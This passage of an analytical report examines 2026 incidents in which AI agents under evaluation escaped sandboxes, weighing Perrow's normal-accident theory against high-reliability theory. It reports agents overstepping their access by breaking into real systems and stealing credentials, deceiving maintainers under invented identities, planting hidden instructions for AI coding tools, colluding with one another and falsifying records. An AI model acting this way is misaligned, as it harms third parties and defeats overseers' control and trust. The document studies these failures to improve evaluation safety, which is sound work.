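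The worst case began when Mythos 5 apparently mistook a public software project for part of the exercise, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*. The agent proposed a malicious change to the project's code. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and posted support from a second invented identity, timed to look independent. It also emailed the project's maintainers under false names and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding tools that might read them.

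A human maintainer rejected the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.

Agents in this test also helped one another, as OpenAI's agents had done through Artifactory earlier that month. One posted public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and left accounts and files that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed.

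AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general network security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring of the test itself as it ran, and the activity had gone on for up to three days. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

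No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox protected the institute from the agents, but it did not protect people elsewhere on the internet.

### The public record to December 2026

In September, people outside the AI companies began to find traces of other agents. Researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen discovered that agents working on web-research tasks had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. OpenAI had deliberately given them controlled access to the web, so editing the wikis was an out-of-scope action.

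Three of the four researchers then linked OpenAI's agents to an attack in May on RubyGems, the public package collection for the Ruby programming language. Willison (2026) sets out their evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many of the packages had "oai" in their name or author details, the code looked like a language model had written it, and the packages used similar tricks to fetch files much like those the wiki agents had sought. Willison finds the last point the most convincing.

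*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 2,000 packages were involved and that OpenAI said the agents' tasks were benign. OpenAI was still investigating in mid-September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). RubyGems had to suspend new sign-ups for about four days (*Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign*, Slashdot, 2026). The agents also tried to steal access keys through a flaw that RubyGems fixed more than two months later, and it is unclear whether they succeeded.

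The wiki reports prompted the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to search its own sites. It found edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. The edits apparently began on 12 May, one day after the first test edits on another public wiki and the same day that RubyGems reported its attack. Willison guesses that most of the Wikimedia activity came from the agents behind the wiki messages, or similar ones, so these cases may share an origin, as the Irregular cases do.

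In October, *The New York Times* reported on two cases involving government systems, and Willison quotes its reporting on both. Speaking about a breach of Australia's Medicare system, an OpenAI executive said the company had since added monitoring so that staff could stop training when models used the internet in forbidden ways. In the other case, Anthropic disclosed activity by its agents on websites it did not name. The newspaper's sources said the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website.

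OpenAI has also begun to publish milder cases. *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) describes six reports from training or evaluation, including one of an agent that, without asking the user, put files on the internet to obtain a citation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes two far more serious breakouts, one at Hugging Face and one on OpenAI's own research cluster.

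**Publicly reported escapes in 2026** (a dash marks a detail that the account named in the row does not give)

| Organisation and case | Setting | Kind of escape | Who detected it | Harm | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | Test | Breakout | Hugging Face; OpenAI later recognised its own agents | Agents controlled production systems and took credentials and private data | OpenAI |
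| OpenAI: its own research cluster, July | Test | Breakout | OpenAI's monitoring | Agents read 956 secrets and may have exposed internal systems | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, with Irregular: four incidents, the earliest in January | Test | Open-path incident | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | Data theft, deleted records, malicious package on 15 systems | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | Test | Open-path incident | Irregular | Break-in at one website | OpenAI |
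| Meta, with Irregular | Test | Open-path incident | — | Break-in at one company; reported changes to its systems | Claims Journal |
| Google, with Irregular: May | Test | Open-path incident | Irregular notified developers in late July | Break-ins at three companies; no damage, according to Google | Sabin |
| AISI: July | Test | Out-of-scope action | AISI's general security monitoring | Attempts to deceive real people; no resulting harm found | AISI |
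| OpenAI: public wikis, from May | Training, by Willison's description | Out-of-scope action | Outside researchers | Defaced wiki pages | Willison |
| OpenAI, as researchers believe: RubyGems, May | — | Probably out-of-scope action | RubyGems saw the attack; outside researchers linked it to OpenAI | Suspended sign-ups; attempted theft of keys | Willison |
| OpenAI: Wikimedia, from May | Probably training | Probably out-of-scope action | Wikimedia Foundation | Unauthorised edits and heavy traffic | Willison |
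| OpenAI: Australian Medicare | Apparently training | — | — | A breach, of unstated extent | Willison |
| Anthropic: US visa form | — | — | — | 20 incomplete applications, none processed | Willison |
| OpenAI: files put online for a citation | Training or test | Probably out-of-scope action | OpenAI | Upload without the user's permission | Chan |

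## The case that escapes are normal accidents

People who regard escapes as normal accidents expect that, even after engineers fix the faults behind known escapes, the next one will come from a combination of small failures that nobody thought to look for.

Perrow developed this argument after a 1979 accident at a nuclear power plant and extended it to other industries in *Normal Accidents* (1984; enlarged edition 1999). He held that in some systems small failures are bound to interact eventually in ways that defeat the safeguards. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent, and wrote that "it is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

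### From a broken part to a system accident

Perrow divides a system into four levels. In a power plant, a valve is a part, a steam generator is a unit made up of many parts, a cooling system is a subsystem, and the plant is the whole system. He calls damage an incident if it is limited to a part or a unit, even if it stops production, and an accident if it reaches a subsystem or the whole plant and disrupts its work. By analogy, the crash of a practice machine during a hacking test is an incident, while losing control of a package service that thousands of sandboxes use is an accident.

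Most accidents are component-failure accidents, in which one or more failures cause damage through a sequence that people had anticipated. A dam collapse is an example, because the result may be terrible but puzzles nobody. In a system accident, Perrow's other name for a normal accident, several failures interact in a way nobody had anticipated. The failures may be in the design, equipment, procedures, operators' actions, supplies or surroundings, and each may be trivial.

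Standard methods of risk analysis are much better at finding failures of single components than failures that involve several at once. The Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, in *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, explains that an analyst typically takes one component at a time and asks how it might fail, but cannot do the same for every combination. A system with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three.

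### Three Mile Island

Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) traces the 1979 accident at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant to minor faults. A leaking valve let water into a system that purified the plant's water, and this probably set off the rest. A relief valve then stuck open, so the reactor began to lose cooling water. The control room indicator showed the valve as closed because it registered only that the signal to close had been sent. The plant also had little time in reserve, because its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other designs.

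The operators saw pressure falling in the reactor core but rising in the pressuriser, the vessel that regulates it. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly. They were afraid the pressuriser would fill up completely, which could damage the plant, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do. The core was already short of water, and more than half of it melted. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia entry summarising his theory, that the whole core might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

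Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have handled any of the four alone, but together the failures produced symptoms that nobody understood. So many alarms went off that operators had to silence some, and the computer's printed log fell an hour and a half behind. Staff dismissed a sudden jump in pressure as an instrument fault, which was reasonable because other instruments were faulty.

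In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at about 9% of its capacity, and they found the fault before it damaged the core. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, then urged the company to warn all its customers. They were still waiting for an answer when the accident at Three Mile Island began.

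Perrow denies that this was a failure of communication. The company had other priorities, its experts disagreed about whether the advice was safe, and the regulator received about 2,000 event reports a year. Nobody could tell which memo mattered until after the accident. Even then, it was hard to settle on the right advice. The new instructions proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and the industry returned to instructions closer to the old ones.

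This part of the argument is more open to challenge than the rest. It is plausible that nobody in the control room could have understood the accident in time, but engineers had described the operators' mistake in writing more than a year earlier, which makes it harder to believe that nobody could have prevented it.

### Complexity, coupling and who should decide

Perrow attributes normal accidents to two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, the degree to which the system's parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. In complex systems, parts sit close together or depend on a shared component, subsystems are interconnected, and feedback loops run between them. Controls affect one another, substitutes are scarce, and staff rely on indirect information about processes they only partly understand.

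One of Perrow's examples is a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck near New Orleans. The gash happened to be beside the pump room. Oil seeped through the pump room into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engines, but they were close enough together for a leak to create one.

Perrow calls ordinary, expected interactions linear, and says they are the most common kind even in the most complex systems. Size is a poor guide to complexity. For example, he classes fighter plane production as linear, because the steps follow a planned order, but universities as complex.

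A tightly coupled process has no slack. Its steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and only one method will reach the goal. Staff have few spare resources, and the only backups and substitutes are those the designers provided in advance. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause and improvise.

The two properties are independent, so Perrow places industries on a four-cell chart. Industries in each cell need a different way of distributing authority.

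**Perrow's chart, with examples from each cell**

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport: central control | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions: central and local control, which conflict |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing: either will work | Universities, research firms: local control |

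Perrow doubts that an organisation can fully meet the conflicting needs of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets failures interact in unexpected ways, so the people closest to the equipment, who have the best chance of working out what is happening, need the freedom to act. Tight coupling lets trouble spread quickly, so someone with a view of the whole system also has to give orders that others carry out at once. Perrow found that risky systems usually erred towards central control, and he saw no clear way out short of a massive redesign that would make them less efficient.

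OpenAI's handling of its June alert shows how the dilemma might arise on a test platform. The on-call staff, who let the run continue, knew about the agents' message board but lacked the overall picture. The leaders who dealt with the compromised server a week later had more authority but did not know about the board. This was a true dilemma, however, only if no workable arrangement could have met both needs. The on-call staff could have stopped the run, and doing so would have caused little harm if they were wrong.

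### Where an evaluation platform belongs on the chart

According to a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, Perrow would have called a computer program tightly coupled but linear, because errors spread within microseconds but the steps follow a predetermined order. An agent chooses each step in response to the last, so a platform that runs thousands of agents has no predetermined order. This moves the platform towards the complex side of Perrow's chart, although how far depends on what the agents share.

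OpenAI's agents shared a lot through the package service. Perrow calls this kind of component a common-mode connection, because it serves several functions and its failure affects all of them. A platform that gave each sandbox its own package store, with no route to the others, would be much more linear.

Interactions between runs are further evidence of complexity. OpenAI's agents copied one another's methods on the message boards, so each success made the next more likely, creating a feedback loop that nobody had designed. Failures in a power plant coincide by chance, whereas agents look for connections and repeat the useful ones. A platform full of agents should therefore produce unplanned interactions sooner than a plant of similar complexity would. Critics can argue from the same fact that testers who know agents search for ways around obstacles have less excuse for being surprised when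 an agent finds one.

The number of agents matters mainly because of these interactions. Ten times as many separate runs create about ten times as many opportunities for an escape, but if agents can communicate, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. The 1,200 or so agents that used OpenAI's second message board could have formed about 720,000 pairs. Irregular also ran thousands of simulations, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that agents in one affected agents in another, so the number of simulations is weaker evidence of complexity.

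It is harder to judge how much the staff could see. In early July, OpenAI's responders treated what they saw as a compromised server and repaired it, much as the operators at Three Mile Island had interpreted strange readings as signs of a familiar problem. But OpenAI had transcripts, which were far better than any information the operators had, even though they were too long for people to read and agents had falsified some of the records. OpenAI had also chosen to run the test without monitoring that it used elsewhere, so the resulting gap in what staff could see should not count as a property of the technology.

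The most contestable placement is where a test platform falls on the scale from loose to tight coupling. Staff can stop a test at almost any moment and lose only time and computing power. A reactor, by contrast, goes on producing heat after it shuts down and still needs cooling. AISI halted all its runs within an hour of its alert. OpenAI's responders took much longer to stop the tests on its research cluster, but no physical process prevented them from stopping sooner. By these standards, a test platform is loosely coupled and belongs with universities and research firms.

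The argument for tight coupling depends on what happens after an agent escapes. Hugging Face's credentials were on the message board within half an hour of the theft, and the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published reached 15 systems in about an hour. Stopping the agents would not have cancelled the stolen credentials or removed the package. The agents also had many ways to reach their goals. Perrow treats this as a sign of loose coupling because it helps people recover from a failure, but here it helped the agents get around barriers.

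A platform may therefore become more tightly coupled during an escape. SINTEF describes a similar change in other industries. The organisational theorist Karl Weick argued that crowding, poor visibility and errors in communication made Tenerife airport more complex and more tightly coupled on the day two jumbo jets collided there in 1977. On the Norwegian oil platform Snorre A, planners had not considered a well repair especially complex. When the repair went wrong and gas escaped, the crew shut down the main power supply to avoid igniting the gas, but they needed that power to pump heavy mud into the well.

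The result also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A single sandbox is fairly simple. OpenAI's whole research platform is more complex, and no single organisation designed or could oversee the combination of that platform, Modal's customer and Hugging Face. Perrow used the term "eco-system accident" for when a system's boundaries expand unexpectedly, as when a new reservoir sets off earthquakes. The attack on Hugging Face is a reasonable candidate for the term, although widening the boundary after each accident would make almost any system look complex.

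OpenAI's platform probably belongs well towards the complex side, and is loosely coupled while agents remain inside it. The coupling tightens quickly once they have working access to someone else's computers. Irregular's platform looks much more linear, because the way out was an open internet connection. It resembles another of SINTEF's cases, the Åsta rail disaster in Norway, where a single error was enough to cause a collision on a line without automatic train control. SINTEF finds it hard to call Åsta a clear system accident, because the line had too few defences rather than confusing ones.

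AISI's test fits neither kind of accident well. In his 1981 article, Perrow also described calculated-risk accidents, in which an organisation knowingly accepts a danger. AISI's decision to allow open internet access fits this category, although the institute had not foreseen how its agents would use it.

### How writers on AI have used the theory

Three and a half years before these escapes, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that a normal accident involving AI was only a matter of time. They considered modern AI highly complex because nobody can directly interpret how a large neural network arrives at its output. People could check each stage of older translation software for errors, but a single network has no separate stages to check.

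They considered AI complex but still loosely coupled, because few systems connected one model to another, and expected it to become more tightly coupled, like nuclear plants, as models began to interact directly. They added availability and incompleteness to Perrow's two properties, because anyone can obtain and run many AI models, and because models work only up to a certain level of accuracy and often fail in unfamiliar conditions. They advised keeping coupling loose where possible. For instance, if a language model could operate a car, a screen asking the user to confirm each action would give people a chance to intervene.

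Part of the forecast has held up. OpenAI's agents did interact directly, and the results surprised the company. But the essay underestimated what single systems could do. It described AI as too specialised to start on tasks it wasn't designed for, while the agents of 2026 took up tasks that nobody had given them. Bianchi and colleagues also define coupling mainly as how connected and interdependent components are. Agents that pass methods and credentials to one another are tightly coupled by that definition, but whether they are by Perrow's depends on whether people have time to step in. Much of the disagreement about where to place a test platform comes from this difference in definition.

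*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, applies the theory to the Hugging Face attack itself. It argues that accidents come with complicated technology and that society should expect and even welcome them, because an accident that investigators can understand exposes weaknesses before malicious attackers exploit them, as the Morris worm did in 1988. The essay also argues that prohibiting whole categories of experiments would slow progress without making anyone safer, so it recommends building institutions that can respond quickly.

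The essay is more persuasive about learning from accidents than about whether this one was normal in Perrow's sense. It does not discuss coupling, trace which failures interacted, or explain why nobody could have anticipated the result. It also says the truth came out weeks later in a conference talk, but OpenAI had publicly admitted its role five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The essay criticises Perrow for overlooking the possibility that a society might accept the harm from an accident. But in 1981 he wrote that some risk was unavoidable if people wanted things like aircraft and large buildings, and he later called for abandoning only technologies that could cause a catastrophe.

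*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on responsible AI, also uses the theory loosely. It cites Perrow for the idea that failure is a "normal" behaviour available within a system, which designers would probably have removed if they had foreseen it. This keeps the idea that the failure is unforeseen but drops the requirements that several failures interact and that there is little time to recover.

In the strict sense, an escape is a normal accident only if several failures interacted in a way that people could not have anticipated and the system was too tightly coupled for them to recover. Perrow's encyclopedia entry adds that, in the purest case, production pressure plays no part and nobody has done anything seriously wrong. Whether the Hugging Face attack passes this test depends largely on what OpenAI's staff could have worked out in May and June.

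The loose claim, that complex systems sometimes fail, is almost certainly true of test platforms, but little follows from it. Hospital managers can accept that some patients will catch infections and still ask why a particular surgeon didn't wash their hands. Only the strict claim gives a reason to think that better management would not have prevented a given escape, so the loose claim alone is not an excuse for one.

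### Hopkins's objection

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the strict theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its central concepts are poorly defined, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. He also thinks that it offers policymakers very little, and that attempts to expand it with ideas about power and group interests have replaced it with a different theory.

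The charge of vagueness applies to test platforms. Two people could agree on every fact about OpenAI's agents and still disagree about how tightly coupled the platform was, because Perrow lists features without a rule for weighing them. One could call the platform loosely coupled because a run can be stopped, and the other could call it tightly coupled because the attack was fast. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* identifies two related problems: a long record without a normal accident cannot rule out a future one, and an analyst can often define the system so that a given event does or does not count as a normal accident.

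In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) also disputes the theory's main example, concluding that management failures readily explain the accident and that it was not normal in Perrow's sense. If so, it is hard to be confident that any other accident is. Hopkins prefers an approach that emphasises failures to communicate information, and the unanswered memos about Davis-Besse fit it well. An account published by the National Academies likewise attributes the accident to poorly trained or incompetent operators and a regulatory process that lulled managers into neglecting their responsibilities, as well as to machinery that was hard to handle.

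Perrow's encyclopedia entry, published after Hopkins's first article, contains answers to several of Hopkins's points, though it does not mention him. On the objection that the theory's concepts are vague, Perrow cites research by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and, in his view, supported and even extended the theory. The concepts can therefore be measured in at least one industry. Nobody has published a comparable scale for evaluation platforms, so the objection still applies to them.

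Perrow also welcomed Scott Sagan's additions to his theory, which Hopkins regards as a replacement for it. Sagan, a political scientist, studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found that competing group interests often prevented organisations from learning. Perrow took this as a further reason why accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable. But managers can try to change group interests, so Hopkins is right that this explanation differs in kind from one based on valves and feedback loops.

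Perrow largely agrees with his critic that normal accidents are rare. He considers component-failure accidents far more common and says that people could prevent them. He excludes several disasters from his theory, including the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In each case, he writes, designers, managers and workers made large mistakes, and the accident was clearly avoidable. He defends his theory by arguing that rare accidents still matter when the possible damage is enormous.

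This concession makes it harder to call the escapes of 2026 normal accidents as a group. Perrow would assume that an accident was ordinary and preventable until he saw evidence of an unforeseen interaction. On the published facts, he would probably regard Irregular's open connection as a component failure. The serious candidates for normal accidents are OpenAI's two breakouts, in which agents combined a shared service, unknown flaws and one another's discoveries.

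Perrow's experience with the Y2K problem also suggests caution. In a postscript to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he treated the problem, in which many computers could not handle dates after 1999, as the "quintessential" normal accident of the time, according to the publisher's description. Failures occurred when the year 2000 arrived, but they stayed isolated. In his encyclopedia entry, Perrow credited the enormous repair effort and also admitted that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought.

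Believers in the theory misjudged coupling before Y2K, but they had recorded their judgement and could learn from the result. They could also record predictions about evaluation platforms. If the strict theory is right, breakouts that surprise competent staff should be concentrated on platforms where many agents share services and can affect one another, even when those platforms are well run. If such breakouts are just as common on platforms whose runs are fully separate, or disappear from shared platforms once managers take more care, complexity and coupling are the wrong explanation.

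## The case that escapes are preventable

High-reliability theory began as an attempt to explain why some hazardous organisations have so few accidents, a question Perrow's theory leaves open. In 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study such organisations. La Porte had flown for the US Marine Corps, and according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, he arranged for the team to do fieldwork on two US Navy aircraft carriers. They also studied air traffic control and a Californian power company.

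The theory implies that escapes from evaluation sandboxes depend mostly on how testers organise their work, and that testers who organise it well should have very few.

### Reliable work on a carrier deck

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, accept that Perrow's view has support in theory and experience, but present aircraft carriers as an exception that needs explaining. Much of the crew is young and inexperienced, half the officers leave each year, and almost the entire crew changes every forty months or so. The manuals mainly record past mistakes and don't explain how to make the whole ship work.

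One routine task shows how the crew catches errors. A landing aircraft hooks a cable on the deck, and crews must set the four engines that control the cables by hand to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can tear off the hook, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll off the deck. A separate team in a separate compartment sets each engine, so one team's mistake affects only one engine. People at two other stations repeat the settings aloud, and as many as a dozen may be listening for anything out of place.

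By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier *Enterprise*, which took about a million individual settings. No recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members thought that six or seven serious errors had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million settings.

They even think the constant turnover helps. Almost everyone aboard is teaching one job while learning another, and newcomers question established procedures, so the crew is less likely to become complacent.

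All this takes money and time. To save money, the Navy cut one carrier's training before deployment by two weeks. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, at visibly higher risk to people and equipment. Rochlin and colleagues add that the Navy is a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that a ship isn't ready until the situation is already dangerous.

Over the longer term, naval flying has become much safer. Flight Safety Australia, citing the Navy's figures, reports that 776 aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. These totals aren't adjusted for the amount of flying, and better equipment, such as angled flight decks, probably explains part of the drop.

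### Who may stop the work

Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems need both local and central control, and that the two conflict. Carrier crews reduce the conflict by following the chain of command in routine work and, when flight operations speed up, letting the people who know most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, lists this among the project's early findings. She also quotes Karl Weick, who soon joined the group, on organisations with different authority structures for normal, high-tempo and emergency periods.

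On the flight deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority and the obligation to halt operations immediately if something is badly wrong. Superiors may criticise the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor for being mistaken, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. Officers plan the next day's flights mainly by arguing with one another, and a superior steps in only when they can't agree. This informality works because a shared system of ranks, procedures and training lets everyone know what to expect from everyone else.

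A decision to stop is also the easiest one to delegate to junior staff, since a mistaken stop usually only wastes time, especially on a test platform. Under the carrier rule, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had a duty to halt the June run if they thought it was unsafe. The rule would not have helped if they saw the agents' message board but did not recognise the danger.

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini's 1991 article *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* drew on air traffic control and electricity grids as well as aircraft carriers. They describe such organisations as reluctant to learn by trial and error, because the first error might leave no chance to try again.

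But these cases may not refute Perrow. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that most of these systems are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited contact between them and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers can delay or divert planes, particularly in peacetime, when the researchers were aboard.

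This criticism weakens the theory as a reply to Perrow, but it strengthens the case for prevention, because engineers built in the slack on purpose. Leveson and colleagues conclude that accidents are not inherently normal in any industry and that the risk depends on the particular design. A developer can likewise choose whether thousands of sandboxes share one package service.

High-reliability theory holds that an organisation can run a hazardous technology under demanding conditions with very few serious accidents, provided it pays for training, spare capacity and people who watch one another's work. Accidents may still happen, but the theory does not attribute them to careless individuals. Staff who expect punishment have a reason to hide mistakes that managers need to know about. On this view, a preventable escape is a lapse by the organisation, even if one employee chose the wrong setting.

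### The argument applied to the 2026 escapes

The people who called the escapes preventable mostly made practical arguments about security rather than applying the theory. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek made the bluntest one, which Willison (2026) quoted the day after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Ptacek said the event was "only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes." He believed that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable hacking tools, could escape from this kind of sandbox and attack systems on most networks.

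Ptacek offered no test of this, and OpenAI had not yet published its technical report. If he is right, a weak sandbox explains the escape better than an exceptional model does. A 2024 OpenAI test gives him some support, because a version of o1-preview with modest hacking skills reached the computer hosting the test. But that model used a path someone had left open, while the 2026 agents had to find unknown flaws.

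After the technical report came out, security analysts had a better argument, one that does not require anyone to have foreseen the first flaw. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes several analysts who advise IANS's clients. Jake Williams says that OpenAI's security team clearly knew its agents were exploiting Artifactory, yet did not add monitoring that would have caught further exploits. He calls this "nothing short of negligence." Jessica Hebenstreit thinks the report reveals many failures and a lack of controls that could have prevented the attack.

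An unknown flaw is a reasonable excuse for the first compromise of Artifactory, but a weaker one for a second escape through the same service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the known route after the first compromise, so "negligence" may be too strong a word for its response as a whole. But the company largely agrees with its critics about monitoring. IANS reports that, according to OpenAI, its usual safeguards, such as monitoring the models' written reasoning, would probably have flagged the agents' behaviour and let staff intervene sooner.

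Martin Alderson, another commentator whom Willison quotes, suggests that OpenAI was probably running a huge number of benchmarks at once. That would help explain how individual employees missed the signs, but it is less of an excuse for the company, which decided how many tests to run and how many people would watch them.

Anthropic came close to saying outright that its own incidents were preventable. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and said that it or Irregular could have prevented them or made them less likely by checking every route to the internet before testing, monitoring the logs during the tests, and reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly. It also thought the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had told them they had internet access. Anthropic has since changed its explanation of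 why the models acted as they did, but not its view that a sealed network would have stopped them.

Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, though perhaps not as models become stronger. Irregular and Anthropic both benefit from this explanation, because Anthropic's models look better if the fault was in the set-up, and Irregular's customers need to believe that it can fix the problem. Still, the explanation fits the facts, since finding an open internet connection takes no special insight into AI.

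Irregular's claim applies to open-path incidents and is much less reassuring about breakouts. If stronger models can routinely defeat correctly configured barriers, applying today's safeguards more carefully won't be enough.

### Five principles for an evaluation team

The theory's best-known advice comes from Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, another scholar of organisations. Their short article for managers, *Managing the Unexpected*, lists five principles that help people notice small problems and deal with them before they grow. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of the same ideas, describes people who assume that each day will be a bad day, but says this attitude is hard to keep up.

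In the third edition of their book, which has the same title as the article, Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) observe that problems are easier to fix early on, when they are harder to detect. Their example is Washington Mutual, an American bank that collapsed in 2008. Five years earlier, its compliance staff had sampled 270 loans from its subprime lending business and found unacceptable errors in 40% of them. A risk officer later tried to warn the chief executive, who replied that he didn't like to hear bad news and walked out.

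Each principle suggests a practice that an evaluation team could adopt. Between them, IANS, Anthropic and Irregular recommended several of the practices below, without mentioning the theory.

**The five principles and a practice to match each**

| Principle | Weick and Sutcliffe's advice | Practice for an evaluation team |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Encourage people to report errors, and treat each one as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere | Report every unexpected connection or file that an agent leaves behind, even if it did no harm |
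| Reluctance to simplify | Look for evidence against the first explanation | After an alert, compare activity across many runs, as IANS advises, before deciding what happened |
| Sensitivity to operations | Pay attention to the work minute by minute | Check all routes to the internet before a test and monitor its logs, two measures that Anthropic names |
| Commitment to resilience | Correct errors before they get worse, and build spare skills | Rehearse how to isolate an agent and cancel stolen credentials |
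| Deference to expertise | In a crisis, let the people who know most take the lead | Let anyone watching a run stop it, with no penalty for a false alarm |

Irregular also plans to recheck its fictional company names before each run, because someone may have registered a matching website since the last one.

Some of these practices take little time. A team can test a connection in minutes, and permission to stop a run delays nothing until someone uses it. Monitoring and careful review take much longer, which is a problem when a contractor has two or three days to run thousands of simulations. A developer that wanted carrier-like reliability might have to accept later results or fewer runs. Weick and Sutcliffe also warn that managing the unexpected takes more than working through a checklist, so a team could formally adopt all five practices and still miss the next problem.

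### What the success stories leave out

Roberts, who helped to found the field, acknowledges its weaknesses. Most studies choose organisations that the researchers already think are reliable, or ought to be. Such studies can describe what reliable organisations do, but without similar organisations that failed for comparison, they can't establish which practices made them reliable.

She illustrates the problem with an old army story she calls apocryphal. An officer inspecting a gun crew noticed that one soldier always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a First World War veteran explained that the soldier was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had. Some of the habits researchers admired on the carriers may have been equally useless. The carrier studies therefore can't prove that copying a crew's habits would make escapes rarer, although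 the case for checking an internet connection hardly depends on them.

Later work has made the three original cases look less typical. Weick and Sutcliffe report that newer analyses found all three to be the best of their class. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* finds a gap between theory and practice in one of them, air traffic control. *What do we really know about HROs*, a University of Queensland summary, notes that the organisations had run almost without error "in the researchers' view in any case".

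The Berkeley group also studied parts of organisations, such as a carrier's flight operations, and Roberts says researchers need to learn more about how one organisation helps another to fail. This is a serious gap in applying the theory to AI testing. Anthropic blamed its incidents partly on a misunderstanding with Irregular that a well-run team at either company might have missed.

A further objection, that the carriers ran familiar technology with generous resources, is only partly fair, because after 1946 the Navy changed its decks, introduced jets and brought in new landing systems, and crews had to learn to combine them at sea. But they learned over decades and lost many aircraft along the way. Rochlin and colleagues expected the Soviet navy, which had no experience of large carriers, to need several training cycles of two or three years each before it approached Western performance,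 and to lose lives in the process unless it was remarkably lucky. An organisation that is now unwilling to learn by trial and error may still owe its reliability to earlier accidents. AI developers replace their models much faster than navies replace ships, so they have less time to learn how each one behaves.

Critics also complain that nobody agrees on what "high reliability" means. Roberts accepts this and regrets that the term has become a marketing label, but she points to six criteria that Rochlin proposed in 1993. Two of them show how far AI testing is from the original cases. One is that the organisation can't easily trade safety for capacity, but AISI accepted some risk in return for a more realistic test. The other is that outsiders notice and criticise a failure almost immediately, whereas agents had been getting out of Irregular's environments for months before anyone at Irregular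 or Anthropic noticed.

A loose definition also makes the theory hard to disprove. If an organisation with an excellent record has a terrible accident, a defender can say that it was never highly reliable. Leveson and colleagues similarly complain that one side of the debate can cite a plane crash and the other the long decline in crashes, and that neither settles the matter. Hopkins, in *Issues in safety science*, counts both theories among the field's problematic ones.

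Leveson and colleagues also argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety. For example, models attacked real systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations. If each simulation had at least a hundred steps, that is fewer than one attack per million steps, about as rare as a serious setting error on the carriers. The tests were extremely reliable by that measure, but models still broke into real companies' systems.

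### From hospitals to AI laboratories

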